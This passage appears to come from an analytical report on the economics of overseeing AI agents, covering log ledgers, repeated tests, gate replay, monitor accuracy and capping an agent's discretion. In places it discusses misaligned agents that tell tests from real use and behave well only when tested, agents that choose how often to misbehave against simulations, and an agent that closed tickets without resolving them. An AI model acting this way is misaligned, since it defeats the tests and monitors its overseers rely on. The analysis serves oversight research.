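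If writing the ledger takes W tokens, checking a rule against it takes r, and checking a rule against the full log takes R, then k checks take W + k·r tokens with a ledger and k·R without one. The ledger saves tokens once k exceeds W/(R − r). For SHADE-Arena, R is about 30,000 and r about 2,100. Writing the ledger and checking one rule takes 34,000 tokens, so the ledger uses more tokens than rereading for a single rule and fewer for two or more. Eight rules take 45,000–50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 by rereading. The savings are smaller on the customer-service logs, which are much shorter. Seven checks with a ledger on airline and retail logs take a little under half as many tokens as rereading, and on telecom logs the ledger breaks even only at the third check.

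In the basic model, the ledger adds a fixed cost but cuts c_m by a factor of about 14. The residual loss in that model's first worked case varies with the cube root of c_m, so it would fall by a factor of about 2.4.

Accuracy also often improved. Nagarajan and colleagues measured it as AUC, the chance that the reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen violation than to a randomly chosen compliant log. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The narrative ledger significantly outperformed rereading by the same model on four of eight sets of rules, and the researchers detected no difference on the other four. On SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, the ledger's AUC was 0.777, compared with 0.706 for rereading by the same model and 0.713 for rereading by a model more than twice as large. Most of that gain came from the rule about emailing people the user hadn't mentioned,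 so it may not carry over to other rules.

Rereading won where the writer had left out what the rule needed:

- **Computer use.** The ledger scored 0.770 and the full log 0.896, because the evidence was in long files and command outputs. Adding the agent's state-changing actions to a ledger brought the score up to 0.855, but the reader then had to get through 14,900 tokens instead of the full log's 16,800, and most of the saving was gone.
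- **Message contents.** On two rules that depended on what a message said or whether the user had asked for something, the ledger trailed by 0.127.
- **Who acted.** In the telecom logs, customers could also use tools, and ledgers often failed to record whether the customer or the agent had done something. This caused most of the ledger's false alarms on one rule.

A ledger can therefore lower both c_m and φ. The table below uses the loss function from the φ example with invented values of φ, sets c_a = 1, and leaves out the cost of writing the ledger.

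| How the principal checks | c_m | φ | m | a | L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| Ledger that loses nothing | 1/14 | 1 | 57 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 11.4 |
| Ledger that hides 10% of the loss | 1/14 | 0.9 | 32 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 23.8 |
| Ledger that hides 15% of the loss | 1/14 | 0.85 | 29 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 27.8 |

A ledger that hides 10 per cent of the potential loss eliminates about three quarters of the possible saving, and one that hides 15 per cent eliminates nearly all of it. Keeping the full logs and rereading them to check the rules that ledgers handle badly would preserve much of the saving. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the logs anyway, because every later check will miss any fact that the ledger's writer missed.

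The fivefold saving also depends on rules arriving one at a time. When Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules for a calendar agent into a single call, rereading was about as accurate as using ledgers and cost about the same. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence away from the writer.

### Running the same job again

Suppose an agent fails with probability p each time it does a job, and the principal watches n independent runs without seeing a failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So n clean runs bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A bound of 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, and a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. If exactly one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

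This information is worth money because a principal who is wrong about the loss will spend the wrong amount preventing it. In the basic model's first worked case, with both unit costs at 1 and a loss at stake of 1000, the best total is 28. A principal who believes the loss at stake is 8000 buys 19 units each of monitoring and alignment, for a total of 40.5. One who believes it is 125 buys 4 of each, for a total of 48. Re-runs that would correct these mistakes are worth at most 12.5 in the first case and 20 in the second.

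The 3/n rule assumes that runs are independent, and this assumption can fail in several ways. The simplest is that a re-run may be a copy. A program that starts from the same inputs and the same *seed*, the number that fixes its random choices, can repeat itself exactly. In a sandbox experiment reported in *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that an unchanged model reproduced every logged episode when given the logged inputs and seeds. Exact copies are useful for checking that a log is genuine, but any number of them count as only one observation. To estimate a failure rate, the principal has to change the seeds.

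Runs can also share a cause of failure. Suppose 300 clean runs cover ten kinds of task, thirty times each, and the agent either always fails or never fails at a given kind. The principal then has only ten independent observations, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent (3/300) that 300 independent runs would give.

An agent that can tell a test from real use undermines the rule more than either of these. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would have an independent 1 per cent chance of writing insecure code in each task. After 1,000 clean tests,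 the company puts the odds that the assistant is misaligned below 1 in 20,000.

Kovařík and colleagues present this calculation as naive. If a misaligned assistant recognises tests and behaves well in them, it passes all 1,000, and the odds that the assistant is misaligned don't change. The result also depends on the assumption that a misaligned assistant misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks. If it misbehaved in only 0.1 per cent, it would have a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, and the company should still think it about 27 per cent likely that an assistant that passed them all is misaligned.

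Testing is much more powerful when the principal can keep the agent from knowing which runs are real. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal who can't punish the agent or restrict its options, but can simulate the task and obscure whether a run is a simulation. Such tests screen out misaligned agents and discipline those that pass. Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024) quotes the paper's result that adding tests lets the principal screen or discipline as well as it likes. If the principal can't commit to a testing plan, testing helps only when the agent can't tell which runs are real.

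*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses similar games as test problems for algorithms. A misaligned agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving, but gets nothing if it misbehaves in a simulation. In a simplified version worked out for this report, the agent can't tell the runs apart, so it misbehaves with the same probability q in each. With n simulations before a single real run, its expected payoff is (1 − q)ⁿ(1 + 9q). The q that maximises this is 100 per cent with no simulations, 44 per cent with one and 11 per cent with four. With nine or more, the agent does best by never misbehaving.

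The principal needs more tests as the temptation to misbehave grows. If misbehaving were worth 1,000 times as much as behaving, the principal would need 999 tests. The method also depends on simulations that the agent can't recognise, which become harder to build as agents get better at detecting them.

### Replaying a log under a different rule

Replaying recorded episodes with one thing altered can help a principal estimate the slope of L, which the first-order conditions require. Zhao and colleagues study how well this works when an organisation wants to change an agent it already runs and has only its existing logs.

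In the main set-up, an agent proposes tool calls, a second model scores how risky each call looks, and a *gate* allows or blocks the call based on its score. A stopping gate ends the episode at the first call that scores above a threshold. A retry gate refuses that call and lets the agent try something else. The logs come from a gate that let every call through, and the organisation wants to know how much harm would remain under a stricter gate.

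If an episode has four calls with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, a new gate with a threshold of 0.94 would have let the first two calls through, as the old gate did, so the log is a reliable guide up to the third. If the new gate then stops the episode, the organisation has to decide how large a loss to assign to a stopped job, since its logs contain no stopped jobs. It also has to know when the harm occurred, because a stop at the third call would have prevented harm done by the fourth call but not harm done by the second. If the gate allows retries, the log is no help after the third call, because the agent never faced a refusal.

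Logged episodes fall into three groups. If the two gates make the same decisions throughout, the log shows the outcome. If the new gate would stop the agent, the outcome can be calculated from the log and the declared cost of a stop. If the agent would have carried on differently, the organisation needs to find similar cases in the log, do new runs from a saved copy of the sandbox, or report the range between the best and worst possible outcomes.

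Zhao and colleagues tested this on 7,200 logged episodes of an agent working at a command line. They counted breaking a declared policy as harm, which happened in about 34 per cent of the episodes. They considered two retry gates, one that would have intervened in 14 per cent of the episodes and a stricter one that would have intervened in 41 per cent. They would approve a gate if they could show with 95 per cent confidence that the harm rate was at most 25 per cent and the task success rate at least 37 per cent.

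| Share of episodes with harm | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the log alone | 0.244–0.345 | 0.100–0.451 |
| With re-runs of the open episodes | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| In live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| If a refusal counts as a stop | 0.2445 | 0.1002 |

The log alone was not enough to decide whether to approve either gate. Re-running only the blocked episodes, from copies of the sandbox saved just before each risky call, supported approving the stricter gate and rejecting the looser one, as the live runs did. Once the log existed, this took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. The shortcut of counting each refusal as a stop would have led to approving the looser gate, which the live runs showed to be too harmful.

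In the live figures, stepping in on the first 14 per cent of episodes cut harm by about 0.057, or 0.40 per episode affected. Stepping in on another 27 per cent cut it by a further 0.123, or about 0.46 per episode affected. Two gates are too few to draw a curve, but these show no sign of diminishing returns.

Targeted re-runs can give wrong results because a restored sandbox may differ from the real situation. The resulting error in the overall harm rate is at most the share of open episodes multiplied by the restoration error. The stricter gate left about 35 per cent of episodes open, and its live harm rate was 0.085 below the ceiling. A restoration error of about 24 percentage points could therefore have hidden the whole margin, regardless of the number of re-runs.

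A long log can also lack the one field that matters. On 300 command-line episodes, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm under a stopping gate was at most 6.4 per cent. When they kept only whether harm occurred, and not when, they could certify only a limit of 15.9 per cent. More episodes of the same kind would not have closed this gap, because each record would still have lacked the timing. Recording when harm occurs is an easy way to raise φ, but someone has to decide to do it before the agent starts work.

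Longer jobs widen the uncertainty for retry gates, because each extra step is another chance for the new path to diverge from the logged one. Over jobs of up to 40 steps, the share of episodes in which the old and new gates agreed throughout fell from 77 to 57 per cent, and the possible range of harm ended up at 4 to 47 per cent. Longer jobs did not widen the uncertainty for stopping gates.

Replacing the model makes the old log almost useless for replay. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so the organisation would have to test it from the start. Retraining an agent also produces a new model, so old records are of limited use for estimating the returns to alignment investment. They seem better suited to estimating the effect of more monitoring, which does not change the agent.

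Testing agents separately can also misstate the risk when they share files or memory. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent worked in a folder for up to seven steps before a second agent took over. The second agent caused harm in 17.8 per cent of runs when tested in a clean folder, but in only 11.5 per cent of runs in the actual relay. Tests from a copy of the folder saved at the handover came within half a percentage point of the relay figure. Both agents broke the policy together four times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. A principal who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore have badly underestimated the risk of a double failure, even though the clean-folder test overstated the risk from the second agent.

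Replay also assumes that the agent doesn't react to the change in advance. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 episodes, more than the replay had predicted. None of the agents in the experiments were trying to evade oversight, and all came from a single family of fairly small models, so the close match between re-runs and live runs may not hold for an agent that is trying to look good.

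### Would a complete audit abolish agency costs?

*The Agency Cost Collapse*, a short commentary by the Institute for Autonomous Companies, makes the boldest claim for records. It puts agency costs at 20–40 per cent of operating costs in large firms, without giving a source, and argues that companies run by AI agents eliminate them "almost entirely". Its reasons are that software doesn't shirk or build empires, and that its owner can audit everything it did at any time. The Institute considers the remaining gap between specification and implementation a problem for engineers.

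In the φ example, this means assuming φ = 1 and c_m = 0, which makes the total cost zero. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt disputes both assumptions. Complete monitoring is rarely possible even with human agents, because principals often hire agents for skills they lack themselves. A company may be unable to tell whether an outside engineer followed the safety standards. Sometimes nobody can yet tell whether an agent's decision was good or bad, as can happen with an investment adviser. AI agents make monitoring harder because they work at great speed and scale, act in unexpected ways, and make decisions that people can't interpret.

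AI monitors would help with speed and scale, but Kolt warns that they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. If people trust agents more because they are monitored, a monitor's failure could also do more harm.

Kolt's point about cost is weakest for rules about recorded actions. A machine reader uses about 2,100 tokens to check whether an agent emailed a stranger, and it can check thousands of logs without human attention. His point about judgement is stronger, because ledgers did worst when a rule depended on what a message meant, and a full record of an online shop's decisions doesn't show whether they were good.

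Agency cost includes the gap between specification and implementation, though the Institute treats it as separate. The agent that closed support tickets without resolving them was costing its principal money, even though an audit against its instructions would have found nothing wrong.

A retrospective audit also comes after the loss. Even if the log had recorded all forty of the purchasing agent's orders in full, the firm would still have overpaid until someone looked. After an audit, the firm might recover money from a vendor, but it can't recall a leaked customer file or restore a database that has no backup. For harms like these, a record counts towards φ only if a person or program reads it before the agent's next step.

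## When more monitoring does not bring diminishing returns

Diminishing returns to monitoring usually come from overlap between checks. Suppose n checks examine the same harmful action, and each independently raises an alarm with probability d. The chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. The last check helps only if all the others missed the action, so it adds d(1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ to that chance. With d = 0.4, the first check adds 0.4, the second 0.24 and the third 0.144.

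Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, applies this formula to an AI agent whose tasks a principal reviews in blocks of n. Each task produces one of two signals, and the principal restricts the agent's access if one particular signal appears even once in a block. An agent that deviates in a certain way produces that signal in 40 per cent of tasks, so the chance of restriction is 1 − (3/5)ⁿ. Liu calculates that the threat deters any deviation that gains the agent less than δⁿ(1 − (3/5)ⁿ) times what it would lose from restriction, where δ is the discount for each period of delay. With δ = 0.9, this multiple is 0.36 for one task, 0.57 for three and 0.54 for five. Longer blocks make detection more certain but delay punishment, and beyond three or four tasks the delay outweighs the added certainty.

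This calculation leaves out honest agents. In Liu's example they produce the same signal in half of their tasks, so the principal restricts them with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is higher than for the deviating agent. Deviating therefore lowers the risk of restriction, so the rule does not deter it. Liu's text bases the rule on the other signal, although the formula fits this one. If the principal used the other signal, the second kind of deviation in the example would lower the risk instead. A principal would do better to count signals over a long block of tasks, because the first kind of deviating agent produces the first signal in 40 per cent of tasks, honest agents in 50 per cent and the second kind of deviating agent in 73 per cent.

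Liu's theorem is about whether more signals from one monitoring system can replace those from another. One system *Blackwell-dominates* a second if the principal could reproduce the second system's reports by adding noise to the first's. The first is then at least as good for every decision. Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz had conjectured that a system that does better on certain statistical measures will dominate once there are enough independent signals. Liu disproves this with a pair of systems in which the one that does better on all these measures never dominates the other, however many signals the principal collects.

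A single signal from the better system helps to distinguish the two kinds of deviation but does not change the odds that the agent is honest. In Liu's example of a choice between continuing and auditing, the expected payoff is 2/3 with or without this signal, compared with 32/45 (about 0.71) with one signal from the other system. Extending the example to two signals reverses the ranking, with payoffs of about 0.79 for the better system and 0.73 for the other. The better system's first signal therefore adds nothing to the expected payoff here and its second adds 0.12, so returns increase.

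Correlation between checks makes returns diminish faster. Suppose every check has an 80 per cent chance of catching each action in one half of all harmful actions, and no chance of catching those in the other half. One check catches 40 per cent on average, but two catch 48 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the checks were independent, and no number of checks catches more than 50 per cent. In general, if d is the average chance that a check catches a harmful action, the second check adds d(1 − d) minus the variance of that chance across actions, which here is 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08. Running one monitoring model five times over the same log is probably close to this case, because copies of a model tend to miss the same things.

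### Alarms that are not worth acting on

An alarm is useful only if the principal acts on it. In an example made up for this report, 10 per cent of an agent's actions are harmful. The principal loses 50 by allowing a harmful action and 10 by blocking a harmless one. Without a monitor, the principal loses an average of 5 per action by allowing everything and 9 by blocking everything, so it allows everything.

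If a monitor classifies each action correctly with probability s, a principal who follows it loses 0.1 × 50 × (1 − s) from missed harm and 0.9 × 10 × (1 − s) from needless blocking, or 14(1 − s) in total. This is less than 5 only if s exceeds 9/14, or about 0.64.

| Accuracy, s | Chance that a flagged action is harmful | Loss if the principal follows the monitor | Lowest available loss |
|---|---|---|---|
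| 0.5 | 10% | 7 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 14% | 5.6 | 5 |
| 0.64 | 17% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 21% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 31% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Blocking an action is worthwhile only if the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1/6. At an accuracy of 0.6, a flag from the monitor raises that chance but still leaves it below 1/6, so the principal should ignore the monitor.

The principal should therefore buy either no accuracy or a lot of it. Suppose that accuracy s costs k(s − 0.5)² per action. If k is above 24.5, the principal does best without a monitor. Once k falls below that, the best choice jumps to an accuracy of about 0.79, and the principal never chooses an accuracy between 0.5 and 0.79 at any value of k. Some versions of the basic model also led to all-or-nothing choices, but because of how monitoring combined with alignment investment or with its own costs.

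Better alignment raises the accuracy a monitor needs to be useful. If training halves the share of harmful actions to 5 per cent, the loss without a monitor falls to 2.5 and the loss from following one becomes 12(1 − s), so the threshold rises to about 0.79. A monitor with an accuracy of 0.75, which used to save 1.5 per action, now saves nothing. Investments in alignment and monitoring are substitutes in this case.

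### Why the first unit can be worth nothing

In 1984 Radner and Stiglitz proved that a small amount of information has no marginal value under fairly general conditions. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate their theorem and extend it. Let θ be the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none. The original theorem assumes finite numbers of possible situations and signals, and two further conditions:

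- The probability of each signal in each situation changes smoothly as θ rises from zero.
- The principal has a best decision that is the same after every signal at θ = 0 and changes only gradually as θ rises.

The marginal value of information is zero at θ = 0. A small increase in θ from there changes how often each signal appears, but this makes no difference while the principal does the same thing after every signal. It also lets the principal adjust the decision, but a slight adjustment to a decision that was already the best gains almost nothing. If information is useful at some higher θ, its marginal value must rise somewhere between zero and that level.

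Buyers who pay a constant price per unit therefore don't buy small quantities of information, and their demand jumps when the price falls far enough. If the first unit costs something and is worth nothing, the net benefit falls before it rises, and Chade and Schlee show that this is true whatever units are used to measure information.

Later work shows when the theorem applies. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) gives a condition on the information alone that makes its marginal value zero, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, show how the decision matters too, using the example of insurance. Someone confident that insurance isn't worth buying gains nothing from slightly better information about the risk. Someone undecided gains the most,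 because a small piece of news settles the choice. Someone already insured gains a little, because they can adjust the amount of cover.

The principal in the example above is confident. If one action in six were harmful, allowing and blocking would have the same expected loss, and any monitoring accuracy above 0.5 would reduce it.

Rare but decisive alarms can also be valuable from the first unit of monitoring, as De Lara and Gossner show for signals that arrive as occasional events. In the example, a check that catches one harmful action in ten and never flags a harmless one cuts the loss from 5 to 4.5. An alarm is worth acting on, however rarely it sounds, if harmful actions trigger it more than 1.8 times as often as harmless ones. A script that looks for emails to strangers may well pass this test when a model's vague suspicion score doesn't.

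Several weak checks can be useful together if their errors are independent. One monitor with an accuracy of 0.6 is worthless here, but using two and blocking only what both flag reduces the loss to 4.64. A second monitor that always agreed with the first would add nothing. Chade and Schlee note that models that measure information by the number of independent observations often avoid the zero marginal value, but they also construct one in which returns increase throughout. They cite a result by Moscarini and Smith that returns to further observations eventually diminish when there are finitely many situations and actions.

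### Choosing which information to buy

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that whether information has increasing returns depends on how one measures it. He measures it by how far it moves beliefs on average. If the decision-maker can choose the most useful kind of information for each amount, the first unit always has positive value and returns never increase. If an adversary chooses the kind instead, small amounts are almost always worthless. A principal whose agent influences what appears in the logs may be closer to the adversarial case, although Whitmeyer doesn't discuss AI agents.

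Returns don't increase in the favourable case because the principal can check some actions accurately and leave the rest unchecked. A monitor with an accuracy of 0.6 on every action saves nothing, whereas one with an accuracy of 0.9 on a random tenth of actions saves 0.36 per action on average. Checking a fifth saves twice as much. The all-or-nothing choice therefore applies to the quality of each check, so a principal with a small budget should check a few actions accurately.

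All these results except Liu's deterrence calculation concern a single decision-maker facing fixed odds. Chade and Schlee warn that extending their argument to games, including those between principals and agents, is not straightforward. In *Monitoring and Hierarchies* (1985), Singh also finds a zero marginal value in a principal–agent model, under mild assumptions. In the single-decision-maker models, the threshold comes from the principal's own decision, so it applies equally whether the principal is monitoring a person, a program or a machine that breaks down at random.

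### Set-up costs

Fixed costs also make small amounts of monitoring a poor investment. A firm may have to build a logging system, label examples of harm and test the monitor before it can start monitoring. Suppose this costs 36,000 and produces a monitor with an accuracy of 0.9, which saves 3.6 per action in the example above. Ignoring running costs, the monitor pays for itself only after 10,000 actions.

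In the first worked case of the basic model, where alignment investment has a unit cost of 1, the best total without monitoring is about 62. If monitoring has no set-up cost, the principal starts buying a very small amount when its unit cost falls to about 32. With a set-up cost of 20, the principal waits until the unit cost falls to about 3.9 and then buys about 3 units at once.

A firm with a million actions to check can spread the set-up cost of a good monitor across all of them, so the set-up cost per action is very small. This favours large users of AI agents, and suppliers who can build a monitor once for many customers. Scale does not help a monitor meet an accuracy threshold, however. If a single monitor's accuracy of 0.6 is below the threshold, it is useless however many actions it checks.

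### When closer monitoring does harm

Someone who decides alone can always ignore free information, so it can't make them worse off. A principal can be worse off with it, because an agent who expects the principal to use it may act differently. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken incentives by making it harder for the principal to commit to threats.

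Suppose a worker can cut the chance of failure from 50 to 10 per cent by taking care. Taking care lowers the worker's payoff by 2, and keeping the job raises it by 10. If the firm replaces everyone who fails, care is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the worker, so the worker takes care. Now suppose the firm can cheaply find out whether a worker who failed is capable, but not whether they took care. It will want to keep the capable workers, who make up four fifths of its staff. A worker who doesn't know which group they are in then sees only a one in five chance of losing the job after a failure. Care is now worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 2, so the worker stops taking care.

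Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) point out that observing more can hurt parties only if they can't commit not to renegotiate. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, finds that cutting the flow of information can also give an agent stronger incentives to reveal what it knows.

A principal can also become too harsh, rather than too lenient as in Crémer's 1995 paper. Zhu (2018) studies a principal who monitors privately, so the agent's contract depends on reports nobody else can verify. If the principal adds information that is imprecise but very sensitive to effort, the principal can no longer commit to not being too harsh. Even when the existing monitoring system works well, adding such information can mean that the agent makes no effort under the best available contract.

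These arguments can apply to AI agents when the supplier or the agent responds to expected consequences, and the supplier is the clearest case. A customer may threaten to leave after any serious failure, but stay after learning from the logs that the failure was unusual and the product is still the best available. A supplier who expects this has less reason to prevent failures. The arguments apply to the agent itself only if its behaviour responds to expected penalties, perhaps because of how its developer trained it. Software may make it easier for the customer to commit to a penalty, because a program can revoke access after any violation without anyone reviewing the case. The customer would then sometimes lose a good agent unnecessarily, and would need to resist overriding the program.

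Monitoring can also reduce an agent's willingness to work. In the experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), principals could impose a minimum level of performance before agents acted. Most agents performed less well under a minimum, and the principal's payoff did not rise steadily with control. Most of the agents who responded negatively said they saw the decision to impose a minimum as a sign of distrust. The experiment is only indirect evidence about m, because m measures observation and a minimum requirement limits what the agent can do.

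This effect comes from how people react to distrust, which is weak evidence that software would react the same way. It may still matter for an AI project if the monitoring also covers the staff who work with the agent. Language models learn from human writing and might imitate such reactions, but a principal would have to test for that. An AI agent can also respond to control in ways that hurt the principal without feeling any resentment, for example by making its work harder to evaluate. The command-line agent that often gave up when its instructions mentioned a gate also did less work under control, but there is no sign that it felt distrusted.

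## A delegation model: average bias and uncertainty about bias

A principal can also limit an agent's mistakes without monitoring it, by capping what the agent may do. Bergemann and colleagues use such a cap to study two kinds of investment before deployment. Alignment investment reduces the agent's average bias, and investment in understanding the agent reduces the principal's uncertainty about how biased the agent is. Either one lets the principal loosen the cap, and each makes the other more valuable.

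### An agent that always wants a bit more

Suppose a firm lets an agent decide the size of its orders. The best size for the firm, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest order the firm ever needs. The agent sees θ but the firm doesn't. The agent wants an order of θ + b, where b ≥ 0 is its bias. The firm's loss from an order of x is (x − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

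The firm doesn't know b, only its average b̄ and its variance σ². Alignment investment lowers b̄. Investment in understanding lowers σ², for example through behavioural tests or *interpretability* research, which examines a model's internal workings.

This second investment differs from monitoring, m, because it is made before the agent starts work and informs only one decision, the level of the cap. Monitoring can catch a bad order or lead the firm to change the cap later. The model contains no monitoring, and the firm never learns anything from an order. If it could learn from orders, one thorough audit would be enough to reveal the agent's bias. For example, an agent that orders 0.6 under a cap of 0.8, when the right order was 0.4, must have a bias of 0.2.

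Bergemann and colleagues concede that their framework is static, and that a principal might change its rules after seeing what the agent does. Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, a commentary on their paper, objects that testing an agent once and then letting it run omits the continuous correction that engineers build into control systems.

### Where to set the cap

With no cap, the agent always orders b too much. The firm's average loss is then b̄² + σ², so a unit of variance adds as much to the loss as a unit of squared average bias.

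With a cap C, the agent orders θ + b if that is below C, and C otherwise. Raising C slightly changes only the orders at the cap. Some of these are already too large and get worse, while others are too small and get better. For an agent with bias b, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − C)². Averaging over the possible values of b and setting the result to zero gives (1 − C)² = b̄² + σ², so the best cap is

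C* = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

The formula holds only if no possible bias exceeds C*. An agent with a larger bias would order exactly C every time, so its loss would change with C at a different rate than the formula assumes. For example, if b were 0 or 0.8 with equal probability, the formula would give a cap of 0.43, but the best cap would be about 0.59.

When the condition holds, the minimum loss is

L* = (b̄² + σ²) − (2/3)(b̄² + σ²)^(3/2) − (2/3)E[b³]

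where E[b³] is the average of b³. The first term is the loss with no cap, and the other two are what the cap saves.

Suppose b is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. Then b̄ = 0.2, σ² = 0.01 and the best cap is 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78. The last column of the table shows the loss if the firm knew b and set the cap to match.

| Bias | No cap | Shared cap of 0.78 | Cap fitted to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
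| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0108 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.0556 | 0.0540 |
| Average | 0.050 | 0.0332 | 0.0313 |

The shared cap cuts the average loss by a third. It slightly harms the firm if the agent has the smaller bias, because it blocks some large orders the firm needs.

The firm could also do without the agent and always order 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Without a cap, the agent is worth using only if √(b̄² + σ²) is below about 0.29. With the best cap, using the agent is never worse than the fixed order. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study whether to delegate at all in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They prove that a principal willing to hand over every kind of decision needs an agent with almost perfectly aligned values. For a particular kind of decision, a misaligned agent can still be worth using if it knows more than the principal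 or has more options.

Asking the agent about its bias would not help. The firm would like to give the less biased agent a cap of 0.9 and the more biased one a cap of 0.7, but both would claim to be the less biased one, and the loss would rise to 0.036. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permitted actions does better than a single cap. Any menu that induces agents to report honestly must give more biased agents looser limits, but the firm wants to give them tighter ones.

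Letting a second AI system set the cap works only if that system is well aligned. In a later example, Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak monitor that can detect the agent's bias and chooses what the agent may do. An unbiased monitor would achieve the loss of 0.0313 shown in the table. Their formulas imply that a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would result in a loss of about 0.037, which is higher than under the shared cap.

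### Substitutes in control, complements in value

The best cap depends only on the sum b̄² + σ². Cutting the variance σ² by 0.01 therefore lets a firm loosen its cap by the same amount as cutting the squared average bias b̄² by 0.01, which is why Bergemann and colleagues call the two investments substitutes in control.

They are complements in value, as the minimum losses below show. The figures are for two equally likely biases, each a distance σ from the average.

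| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0 | Saved by understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| b̄ = 0.3 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 | 0.0009 |
| b̄ = 0.2 | 0.0332 | 0.0293 | 0.0039 |
| Saved by alignment | 0.0217 | 0.0247 | |

Removing the uncertainty is worth about four times as much when the agent is better aligned. With no cap, it would be worth 0.01 in both rows.

For biases spread symmetrically around their average, the cross-partial derivative is

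∂²L*/∂b̄∂σ² = −2 − b̄/√(b̄² + σ²)

which is always negative. Investment lowers both b̄ and σ², and reversing the direction of both leaves the sign unchanged, so a negative value means complements, as it did for L(m, a). Wang and Huang find the opposite sign in a model where the principal can evaluate only part of what the agent does.

The sign is negative because extra bias does harm only when the agent is free to act on it. Under a given cap, a small increase in b raises the loss at the rate 2b(C − b), where C − b is the share of orders below the cap. A badly aligned agent is often at the cap, so its exact bias makes little difference. The firm has more to gain from knowing the bias of a well-aligned agent, which makes more of its decisions freely and also gets a looser cap.

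Bergemann and colleagues don't specify a cost for either investment, but the table can be used to show how costs would affect the choice between them. Suppose that investing in alignment to cut b̄ from 0.3 to 0.2 costs 0.023, and investing in understanding to remove the uncertainty costs 0.002, in the same units as the loss. Alignment alone would reduce the loss by 0.0217 and understanding alone by 0.0009, so neither is worthwhile by itself. Together they would reduce it by 0.0256 at a cost of 0.025, so making both investments is worthwhile.

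Whether understanding has diminishing returns depends on whether it is measured by the reduction in variance or in σ. At b̄ = 0.2, removing the first half of the variance saves 0.0019 and removing the second half saves 0.0020, so returns increase slightly. Halving σ saves 0.0029 and removing the rest saves 0.0010, so returns diminish. Whether the two investments are complements doesn't depend on the unit, because rescaling either one on its own can change the size of the cross-partial but not its sign.

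### When better understanding raises the loss

The effect of a little more variance on the minimum loss is

∂L*/∂σ² = C* − 2b̄

If the cap is below 2b̄, this is negative, so more uncertainty about the bias lowers the loss and better understanding of the bias raises it. The harm from extra bias, 2b(C − b), grows until b reaches C/2, half the cap, and then shrinks as the agent is at the cap more often. Spreading the possible biases around an average above C/2 therefore raises the loss in the worst case by less than it lowers the loss in the best case.

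For example, two agents can each have an average bias of 0.4. The firm knows that the first has a bias of exactly 0.4. The second has a bias of 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability.

| What the firm knows | Loss |
|---|---|
| The bias is 0.4 | 0.0747 |
| The bias is 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.0726 |
| The bias is 0.3 or 0.5, and the firm finds out which before setting the cap | 0.0687 |

The firm does better with the agent it understands less well. But learning more about that agent lowers the loss further, because the firm can then fit the cap to the agent's bias. Bergemann and colleagues' result therefore compares training methods with the same average bias but different spreads. It doesn't imply that testing an agent the firm already has could increase the firm's loss.

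It also requires a very biased agent. If biases are symmetric and never negative, σ can't exceed b̄, and the cap can fall below 2b̄ only when b̄ is above about 0.29, which means the agent overshoots on average by more than a quarter of the range of orders.

A cap can change which training method the firm prefers even when uncertainty about bias is still harmful. Bergemann and colleagues number the methods from 0 to 1, and higher-numbered methods have lower average bias but more uncertainty. A firm that gives the agent full discretion chooses a method numbered about 0.53, while a firm that sets the best cap chooses about 0.82.

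| Method | b̄ | σ | Loss with no cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.307 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.0565 |
| 0.82 | 0.278 | 0.197 | 0.116 | 0.0538 |

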